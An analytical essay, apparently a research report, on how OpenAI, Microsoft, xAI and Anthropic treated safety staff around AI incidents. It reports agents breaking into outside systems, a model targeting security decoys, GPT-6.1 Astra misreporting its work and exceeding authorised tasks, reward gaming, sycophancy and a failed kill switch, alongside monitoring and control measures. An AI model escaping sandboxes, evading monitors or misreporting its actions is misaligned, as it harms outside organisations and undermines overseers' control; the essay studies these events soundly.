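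In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson said its practices remained "really rigorous" and suggested this description was unfair. If the report was right, OpenAI's testers had less time to find problems that might delay a release, even though the company needed them as much as ever.

Product launches explain better than quiet periods why some safety teams fared worse than others. A lack of incidents should weaken every safety team, including testers, whereas launches mainly hurt the teams that do not help release a product.

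### Conflict at the top

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, then quickly rehired him. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal but changed his mind under pressure. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, according to Goldman. Fortune reported that Altman had earlier berated one director, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

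Sutskever, Superalignment's most senior leader, tried to remove the chief executive and never returned to the office afterwards. His team closed six months later. That conflict and the loss of his support explain the timing of the closure better than a quiet period does. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the removal of the directors "sort of sealed the deal", and that safety-focused staff were increasingly marginalised.

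But the board crisis does not explain everything. Kokotajlo's concerns about OpenAI's culture began before it, and Leike complained about the previous years, not just the previous six months. If Superalignment never received the computing power it was promised, the problem may have started soon after the team was announced, before Sutskever lost any standing.

Personal conflict also mattered in cases that had little to do with the board. Gebru and Brundage both ran into limits on what they could publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, wrote of a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and promoting the company, according to TechBriefly. An employer may restrict critical research whether or not it has recently had an incident, and bad publicity could even make the restrictions stricter.

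### Could quiet make the other pressures stronger?

These explanations are compatible with the quiet-period theory. Executives always have reasons to launch sooner and give GPUs to the product team. An incident gives them a reason to do the opposite, but that reason weakens as memory of the incident fades. On this view, quiet periods weaken safety teams by reducing resistance to the pressures of competition and launches.

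None of the companies said it reorganised because of a lack of incidents. Chen said the demands on safety were increasing. Executives might be reluctant to admit to complacency, or might not notice it in themselves. Still, the evidence for competition and personal conflict as causes includes memos, votes and resignation statements, while complacency is largely inferred from timing.

### Safety teams that grew

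OpenAI both created and closed safety teams in quiet periods. It launched Superalignment in July 2023, Preparedness that October and Mission Alignment in September 2024. Superalignment lasted about ten months and Mission Alignment less than a year and a half. This looks more like turnover than steady decline, though frequent reorganisation breaks up the working relationships that safety staff rely on.

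Preparedness also changed leaders often. OpenAI reassigned its first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to other work by April 2025. OpenAI then said it had spread preparedness work across several teams and put its governance under the Safety Advisory Group. In early 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness, according to *OpenAI's Head Of Safety Is Reportedly Leaving As Part Of Company Reorganization* (Chen, 2026). This restored a senior safety job before the Hugging Face breach, but disputes over the Preparedness team resumed within months.

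Some of the safety leaders who left OpenAI went to Anthropic. Leike joined in May 2024 to lead a new team (Improve the News, *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team*, 2024). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led alignment work, followed in August but left within months. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, later joined Anthropic too.

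When a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the total number of safety staff at the two companies stays the same. If interest in safety had fallen across the industry during quiet periods, Anthropic should have been less eager to hire too. Its recruitment suggests that differences between companies mattered at least as much as industry-wide changes in interest. OpenAI still lost a critic who knew its models well.

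### The missing comparison group

All six cases come from a period when leaders rarely had an incident to deal with, so it is unsurprising that the closures fell in quiet months. If 90% of the months were quiet and reorganisations happened at random, the chance that all six would fall in quiet months would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. The real proportion of quiet months is uncertain, partly because concern about distressed ChatGPT users grew in 2025, but the same reasoning applies as long as most months were quiet.

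The table also includes only cases in which something happened to a safety team, so it omits any team that kept the same manager and budget for five years. It also omits product teams that lost their leaders, though OpenAI had many of these. In April 2026, the heads of Sora and of OpenAI's science project announced their departures on the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). By August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) had reported exits from both the business and the safety teams before a planned stock-market listing.

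A better test would compare how often companies close safety teams and other research teams, both in quiet periods and in the year after an incident. The effect of quiet on safety teams would then be roughly

E = (S_q − S_i) − (N_q − N_i)

Suppose, using invented figures, that companies close 30% of their safety teams per year in quiet periods and 10% in the year after an incident, while the rates for other research teams are 25% and 20%. The closure rate in quiet periods is then 20 percentage points higher for safety teams and 5 points higher for other teams. The 15-point difference is the part of the safety teams' increase that quiet might explain.

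The calculation assumes that nothing else affects the two kinds of team differently in quiet periods. A new rival product could break that assumption if it led managers to protect language-model research and cut safety research. The calculation would also need many more teams than OpenAI has. In a company with five safety teams, closing one raises the yearly closure rate by 20 percentage points, which is more than the effect in the example.

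Turnover among safety staff also needs to be compared with turnover among other researchers. Kokotajlo's figures imply that about 47% of OpenAI's long-term safety staff left within months. That is alarming if 10% of other researchers left over the same period, but much less so if 40% did. OpenAI could make this comparison from its personnel records, but it would also need to track people who changed teams.

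## Did incidents strengthen safety staff at OpenAI?

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two incidents of very different sizes. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face. After both, the company gave warnings about its models more weight in launch decisions, and after the second, in training decisions too. There is much less evidence that the staff who produce those warnings became more independent of the executives who act on them.

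Comparing two incidents at OpenAI avoids some of the differences between companies that complicated the earlier cases. But the company's size, its models and most of its safety leaders changed in the 15 months between the two incidents.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with people too readily and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

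According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, since users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

Automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery and was researching emotional reliance, but it had not turned this work into a test that an update had to pass.

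Only the human testers, experienced model designers who talk to each new model before launch, had doubts. None of them explicitly reported flattery. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it launched the update because users in the A/B tests had liked it.

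By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI overruled model designers, so the episode is better evidence of how the company treated expert judgement than of how it treated a safety team. The decision was also easier to defend at the time than it looks in hindsight, because always letting a few testers' vague unease outweigh the data would stop many harmless updates.

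### Did the new rule on blocking launches hold?

On 2 May 2025, a week after completing the rollout, OpenAI said the launch had been "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do this based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery to the launch process and to give hands-on testing more weight.

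The rule gave testers' unease more weight as evidence, but it did not give any named group the right to stop a launch. Someone still had to decide whether the unease was serious enough, and that person could be the same executive who wanted to launch.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI kept the promise over the following year, because a launch that went ahead despite testers' doubts would look the same as one nobody had questioned, unless users complained. The clearest decision in line with the rule came almost 17 months later, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour.

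But that model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI therefore had test results to justify stopping. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep the harder part of the promise, which was to stop a launch when the results look good but experienced testers are uneasy.

### Pauses after the Hugging Face attack

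After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

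Longer delays followed. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, but kept holding back some smaller experiments.

New security requirements changed how researchers worked. Code written by a model now had to run in a stronger sandbox. OpenAI added network controls so that one compromised program could not by itself reach the internet or other internal systems. Work on Astra and all other cyber-related work had to meet the strictest standard. In mid-August, a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

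The attack was not the only reason for these measures. Astra was not involved in it, and that model's test results led OpenAI to pause Astra work that fell short of the new security standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 7 August, the day after the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach.

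OpenAI's posts make it possible to roughly separate the effects of the attack from those of the test results. The attack led to the immediate halt in July and probably to the wider monitoring of training runs. The test results led to the strictest isolation rules and the monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools.

OpenAI had first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, during a quiet period long before its models approached the Critical threshold. The framework affected the company's work within a day of the evaluators' finding. Executives were probably more willing to apply it strictly because they had just experienced a breach, so the case does not show how well the framework would have worked without a breach.

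### A duty to stop suspicious work

Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored its most advanced training runs and employees' use of its strongest models. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a fragment of text) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

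OpenAI's staff are supposed to stop the work if they are still unsure after half an hour, whereas NASA's engineers had to prove that Columbia was in danger. OpenAI's half-hour rule is probably the clearest gain in formal authority for its safety staff after the attack.

Safety staff share this authority with the research team, whose work they may be stopping. The authority applies to alarms about particular activities, so it does not let safety staff block a release or reject a training plan. To judge how much influence it gives them, outsiders would need to know how often an alarm has stopped an important run and who decided when to restart it.

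The monitoring also increased the computing power that OpenAI uses for safety. The estimated overhead is about 20%, similar to the share that OpenAI promised the Superalignment team, but it is 20% only of the computing power used for the monitored inference (running a model). If monitored inference used 40% of OpenAI's computing power (an invented figure), the overhead would be 8% of the total.

The computing power also runs automated monitors, whereas Superalignment's was meant for research that the team chose. But managers may find this computing power harder to withhold. OpenAI could continue product work without giving Superalignment its share. Under the new rules, training runs and evaluations that use tools cannot go ahead without monitoring if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

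### The dispute over the Preparedness team

While OpenAI was tightening security, it was also reorganising the staff who assess catastrophic risk. It had just merged safety into research when, according to the Financial Times, it broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies the break-up.

According to Constantin, nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. This could matter when a model is close to several thresholds at once. A cyber specialist and an AI self-improvement specialist might each find the model just short of dangerous, while someone who saw both results would worry that it could use one ability to extend the other. Head of safety Saachi Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could also notice the combined risk, but both have other work.

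If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI broke up the team within weeks of the attack, when its leaders' attention to safety should have been close to its peak. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that incidents strengthen safety staff. But executives may have planned the change before the attack, and the specialists may have kept their influence in their new positions. Even by OpenAI's account, their reporting line is no more separate from research than it was before the attack.

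### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's evaluators based a new test on the attack. They took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the agents had escaped and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI cited this result to explain why it considered Astra safe enough to release, and called Astra its most aligned model so far.

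Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

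The model had also improved at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two changes may be connected, because a model that has learned to push through obstacles may treat a user's restrictions as obstacles. Jain said finding the right balance was difficult.

OpenAI gave up a planned launch and announced this just before its annual developer conference. The decision is therefore stronger evidence than a new policy or committee that safety findings had gained influence. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, and another breach would have been very damaging that autumn. Customers also already had access to GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

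Jain explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, but it is unclear from the published accounts who made it. The Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise OpenAI's leadership, may have recommended against release and persuaded reluctant executives. It is equally possible that the executives saw the test results and needed no persuasion.

The decision also had limited effects on OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an October safety document for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, and presents GPT-6.1 Sol among the company's latest models. OpenAI kept working on the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the company's updated safeguards for a GPT-6.2 Astra. If the new version does better in the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in, the evaluators changed the product, as they are supposed to, rather than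 only delaying it.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, left after more than three years and published an essay in The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued that OpenAI guarantees failures by fixing problems only when they emerge. He wanted AI companies to learn from specialists in fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, where systems have backups so that a single fault does not cause a disaster.

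Events in 2026 partly support him. OpenAI extended its monitoring to more training runs after its agents escaped, but it had to halt training again after the near miss in September. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's training environments for frontier models no longer have live internet access.

Robinson also cited a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each project doesn't need its own off switch. OpenAI may have built it in response to the failure, which would fit Robinson's description of a company that fixes things after they break.

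But OpenAI sometimes acted without waiting for an incident. It paused work on Astra because of test results, before the model had caused any known harm. In September it proposed its documentation requirement for frontier training, though it described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as a distant goal. In November it acknowledged that its safety-case process would slow releases. If OpenAI follows this process, safety staff will be able to object while there is still time to change a model's training.

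Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but that OpenAI's pace made this next to impossible. His resignation is evidence that at least one experienced employee did not find it easier to change the company from inside after the attack. OpenAI also lost someone whose job was to make its safety work more visible to outsiders.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had pressed OpenAI to change. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading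 AI companies signed a letter calling for such a slowdown.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, describes two internal arguments that preceded the dismissals. One concerned the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes while working on a problem. OpenAI's staff had used these records to investigate the attack. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning from people. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, so he had some access to the people who could act on it.

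The other argument was about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had agreed to let it investigate the attack. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI permitted a limited inquiry and made Korbak the technical contact for METR. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help analyse the records.

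On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that outside experts feared the design would hasten a time when people can no longer monitor how agents reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report "confused".

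OpenAI investigated the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the researchers say they never shared such information outside the company.

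### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. It also said, in the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

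The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He says the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

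Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had needed the access for recruiting and later asked the company to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not a problem.

In a letter published on 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible, let in outside assessors and protect open discussion. They also wrote that the dismissals had left them "worried that the norms inside OpenAI are shifting", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

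Several facts make OpenAI's account plausible. Companies have good reason to protect the designs of their models, and OpenAI had tolerated the researchers' criticism for some time. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that it let him say so, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The researchers feared that their dismissals would end OpenAI's work with METR, but the company signed an agreement with METR in November. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Sam Altman had promised.

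The researchers' account is plausible too. OpenAI has given the public no specific example of mishandled information, and it dismissed three prominent advocates of outside scrutiny at once. A third possibility, which neither side has proposed, is that the researchers broke a rule that many employees break, and OpenAI enforced it against them because it found them troublesome. Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as good security practice. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal and that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's records of how it treated other employees who used Signal would help settle this.

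If Korbak's account of the meeting is right, the head of safety took part in the dismissals. That would make the dispute partly one within the safety staff, between leaders who had to protect the company's secrets and researchers who wanted outsiders to see more.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have weakened the remaining staff. OpenAI lost the employee who knew METR's investigation best from the inside. Korbak says former colleagues are also afraid to talk to third parties. Evaluators who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably talk to fewer outsiders, and may lose allies who could have given their objections more weight.

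### Changes in the five parts of influence

In the table below, + marks a gain for the staff who assess or reduce risk, − marks a loss, 0 means no clear public evidence of a change, and ? means the evidence is disputed or too thin to judge. The scores are judgements based on the public record. The resources column covers people and computing power.

| Step | Who decided | Formal authority | Resources | Reporting line | Timing of consultation | Changed outcomes |
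|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, April 2025 | OpenAI, despite some testers' doubts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | − |
| Rule on blocking launches, May 2025 | Not public | + | 0 | 0 | + | ? |
| Training pauses and security rules, July and August 2026 | Not public | 0 | + | 0 | + | + |
| Response to monitoring alarms, August 2026 | Safety, security and research teams | + | + | 0 | + | ? |
| Preparedness reorganisation, July 2026 | Not public | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
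| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not public; Jain explained it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Robinson's resignation | Robinson | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissals, around 1 October 2026 | OpenAI, after a security investigation | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | ? |

Safety staff gained mostly in resources, timing and outcomes. No step clearly had them report to someone further removed from the people responsible for research and products. The response to monitoring alarms is the only row in which OpenAI has said that safety staff can stop work themselves, and they share that role with two other teams.

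OpenAI's posts attribute the other pauses to "we", which could mean anyone from an evaluator to the chief executive. Safety staff probably supplied the evidence for most of these decisions and helped design the new rules. They may also have recommended some of the pauses, but the public record does not show which ones.

### More weight for findings, or more independence?

A company can stop more work after an incident even if its safety staff are no more persuasive than before. Suppose the safety staff at a hypothetical company want to stop four of its ten launches each year. In a quiet year, executives would stop none of the four on their own, and the staff persuade them to stop one. After an incident, executives would stop three on their own, and the staff persuade them to stop the fourth. The company stops four launches instead of one, but the staff changed the executives' minds about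 only one launch in each year.

This calculation assumes that executives could recognise the three bad launches without help, but at OpenAI they often could not. They needed tests to find out that GPT-6.1 Astra would misreport its actions more often than its predecessor, because a product demonstration could not show this. If they would have launched the model without those results, the staff who ran the tests had a large influence, even if nobody had to argue for delay. By this measure, the attack probably increased the influence of OpenAI's safety staff. They had produced similar findings before it, but the company was more willing to act on them afterwards.

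Independence matters when executives know about a finding and want to go ahead anyway. The only well-documented such disagreement in the two episodes was over the GPT-4o launch, and the testers lost. After July 2026 there is no public example of safety staff stopping a release that executives still wanted, or of executives overruling them. Such disagreements may have happened in private, but there may also have been few of them, because a breach, a second escape and news that an OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database gave executives their own reasons for caution.

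It matters little to users and the public who stops a dangerous model, as long as somebody does. It will matter more when executives turn their attention elsewhere. The monitoring rules and the planned safety documentation could keep executives informed of safety findings, but OpenAI's leadership can change both. Four months of frequent incidents cannot show whether it will. The rule that followed the GPT-4o update is older, so it would be a better test of whether such measures last if OpenAI published its testers' objections along with its launch decisions.

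## Did incidents strengthen safety staff at other AI companies?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders acted more readily on warnings about their models. The record at other companies is mixed. Microsoft closed an ethics team a month after its chatbot misbehaved in public. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it suspected a problem, but it had made its largest transfer of staff to security work months before its leaders knew of any incident.

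### Microsoft closed a team after Bing misbehaved

In February 2023 Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. In long conversations the chatbot insulted users, and it told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. On 6 March it laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products.

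The team's decline had begun before the relaunch. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, it had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. In a recorded meeting afterwards, John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably would not, because "the pressures remain the same", but added that the team was not going away.

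The team's decline therefore began before the chatbot's failure, and the failure did not save the team. One reason may be that the launch succeeded commercially. Microsoft said in March that Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new since the relaunch. It had also told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

The team had predicted problems, but that did not protect it. In 2022 it warned that Bing Image Creator could imitate living artists closely enough to damage Microsoft's brand, and suggested blocking artists' names from prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

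Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said its total investment in responsible AI was growing. Most of the people who left the ethics team in October moved to other parts of the company, and the March layoffs were part of a cut of 10,000 jobs. Bing's failure may have strengthened the remaining safety staff in ways that a story about the closed team would not cover. But the employees who lost their jobs had been studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. If the incident had made executives want more advice about those risks, it is hard to explain why the company laid these employees off when it did.

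### Google and Meta

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people because it had produced historically inaccurate ones. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. An incident like this could weaken responsible-AI staff, since executives may conclude that the company had been too careful about representation.

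In 2026 it emerged that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. Meta also had a test incident that year, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. It is unclear what part safety staff played in that delay, in OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, or in Google's image pause. A comparison of what happened to safety staff therefore has to rely mainly on Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic.

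### xAI's promises and its small safety team

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation. It had given the same explanation for a problem in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This time xAI went further, saying in a statement carried by VentureBeat that it would publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

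A review that employees cannot bypass would have given the reviewers some formal authority, but it is unclear how much of what was promised xAI delivered. By July Grok was producing antisemitic posts, and *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked the company which of the promised checks it had introduced.

The failures do not seem to have led to a larger safety team that year. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens. A small group of senior leaders handled product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

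That month xAI built its image-editing tools into the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok then generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. They had also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact, so even a persuasive warning might not have reached anyone who could act on it.

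After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for a manager to handle law enforcement. If it filled them, its safety staff gained resources. But within weeks Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led its research and safety work, left the company, Fortune (2026) reported. The next day Elon Musk, xAI's founder, reorganised the company into four areas: the chatbot, coding, video, and software run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told employees, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). None of the four areas was named for safety, though safety staff could have worked in any of them.

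One former xAI employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company, a remark repeated in Futurism's *Safety Last*. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk said that some departures were part of a restructuring to work faster. xAI did employ a few safety staff and was recruiting more, so the former employees' remarks are better read as a judgement of how little those staff could change.

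A lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who led research tooling for Grok, instead blames Ba. Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His complaint accuses Ba of ignoring Musk's direction to follow the law and put safety processes in place. It also says Ba would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*. These are allegations, and Kim was not on the safety team. But if they are true, two public failures that year had not made it safe for an engineer to press the subject, and the departure of the executive in charge of safety may have helped the remaining staff.

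As with Bing, the scandal coincided with good news for the product. Daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December. Siddiqui and colleagues also describe Musk promoting a measure of how many seconds users spent talking to the chatbot. An executive who watches such numbers may think the product had a good month despite the bad publicity.

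### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of its models' part in the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. On 23 July 2026, two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its test records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the following day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside partner's test environment should have been sealed but was connected to the internet, and Claude models had used the connection to break into three organisations. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

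Representative Casar's office pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic had said nothing in its answers to suggest its own systems would ever have caught it. The criticism became more serious in August, when Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

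According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and halted its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most reinforcement learning had resumed, while some high-risk environments still awaited manual review.

Several changes outlasted the pauses. A classifier now monitors evaluations for escape attempts, and when it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier covers the higher-risk training environments. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must seal their test environments and monitor the model live. These measures are probably useful tools for safety staff, because nobody has to persuade a research manager to end a suspicious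 run. How much authority they give safety staff depends on who can adjust the classifier or restart the work, which Anthropic does not explain in its post.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of its models' behaviour. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. This change matters for the staff because recklessness in a model gives alignment researchers a reason to ask for different training, whereas a misconfigured environment is a problem for an engineer to fix.

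The investigation uncovered an earlier decision of that kind. While training Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious software, Anthropic compared versions trained with and without exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. The version without them had slightly worse alignment results, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version. It later called dropping the exercises a mistake and said it would not accept such a compromise for more powerful models. Outsiders will find this promise as hard to check as the one OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

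### Engineers moved and authority given

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was assigning 150 product engineers to security, and treated this as a response to the incidents. Anthropic's own post dates the effort to early April, when nobody at the company knew about any of the four.

Anthropic's security team directed the effort, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. In the same month, the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about four weeks, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review.

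Anthropic's stated reasons are growing exposure to attack, wider use of agents inside the company, and faults that staff had found in training. In February, for example, it had discarded three days of one model's training because the model was learning to game its rewards. If this account is right, a security team won priority over product work in a quiet period because of forecasts and internal findings. That is hard to reconcile with the view that companies invest heavily in safety only after an incident. The account comes from Anthropic, though, at a time when the company had reason to show that it had been careful.

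Moving engineers is also different from giving safety staff authority. If the 150 engineers each spent three months (an invented figure) on the effort, they would do 37.5 years of one engineer's work, which would take a permanent team of ten almost four years. The systems they repaired would stay repaired. But once the engineers returned to their products, they would have no say in the next launch, while the permanent team could still object to it.

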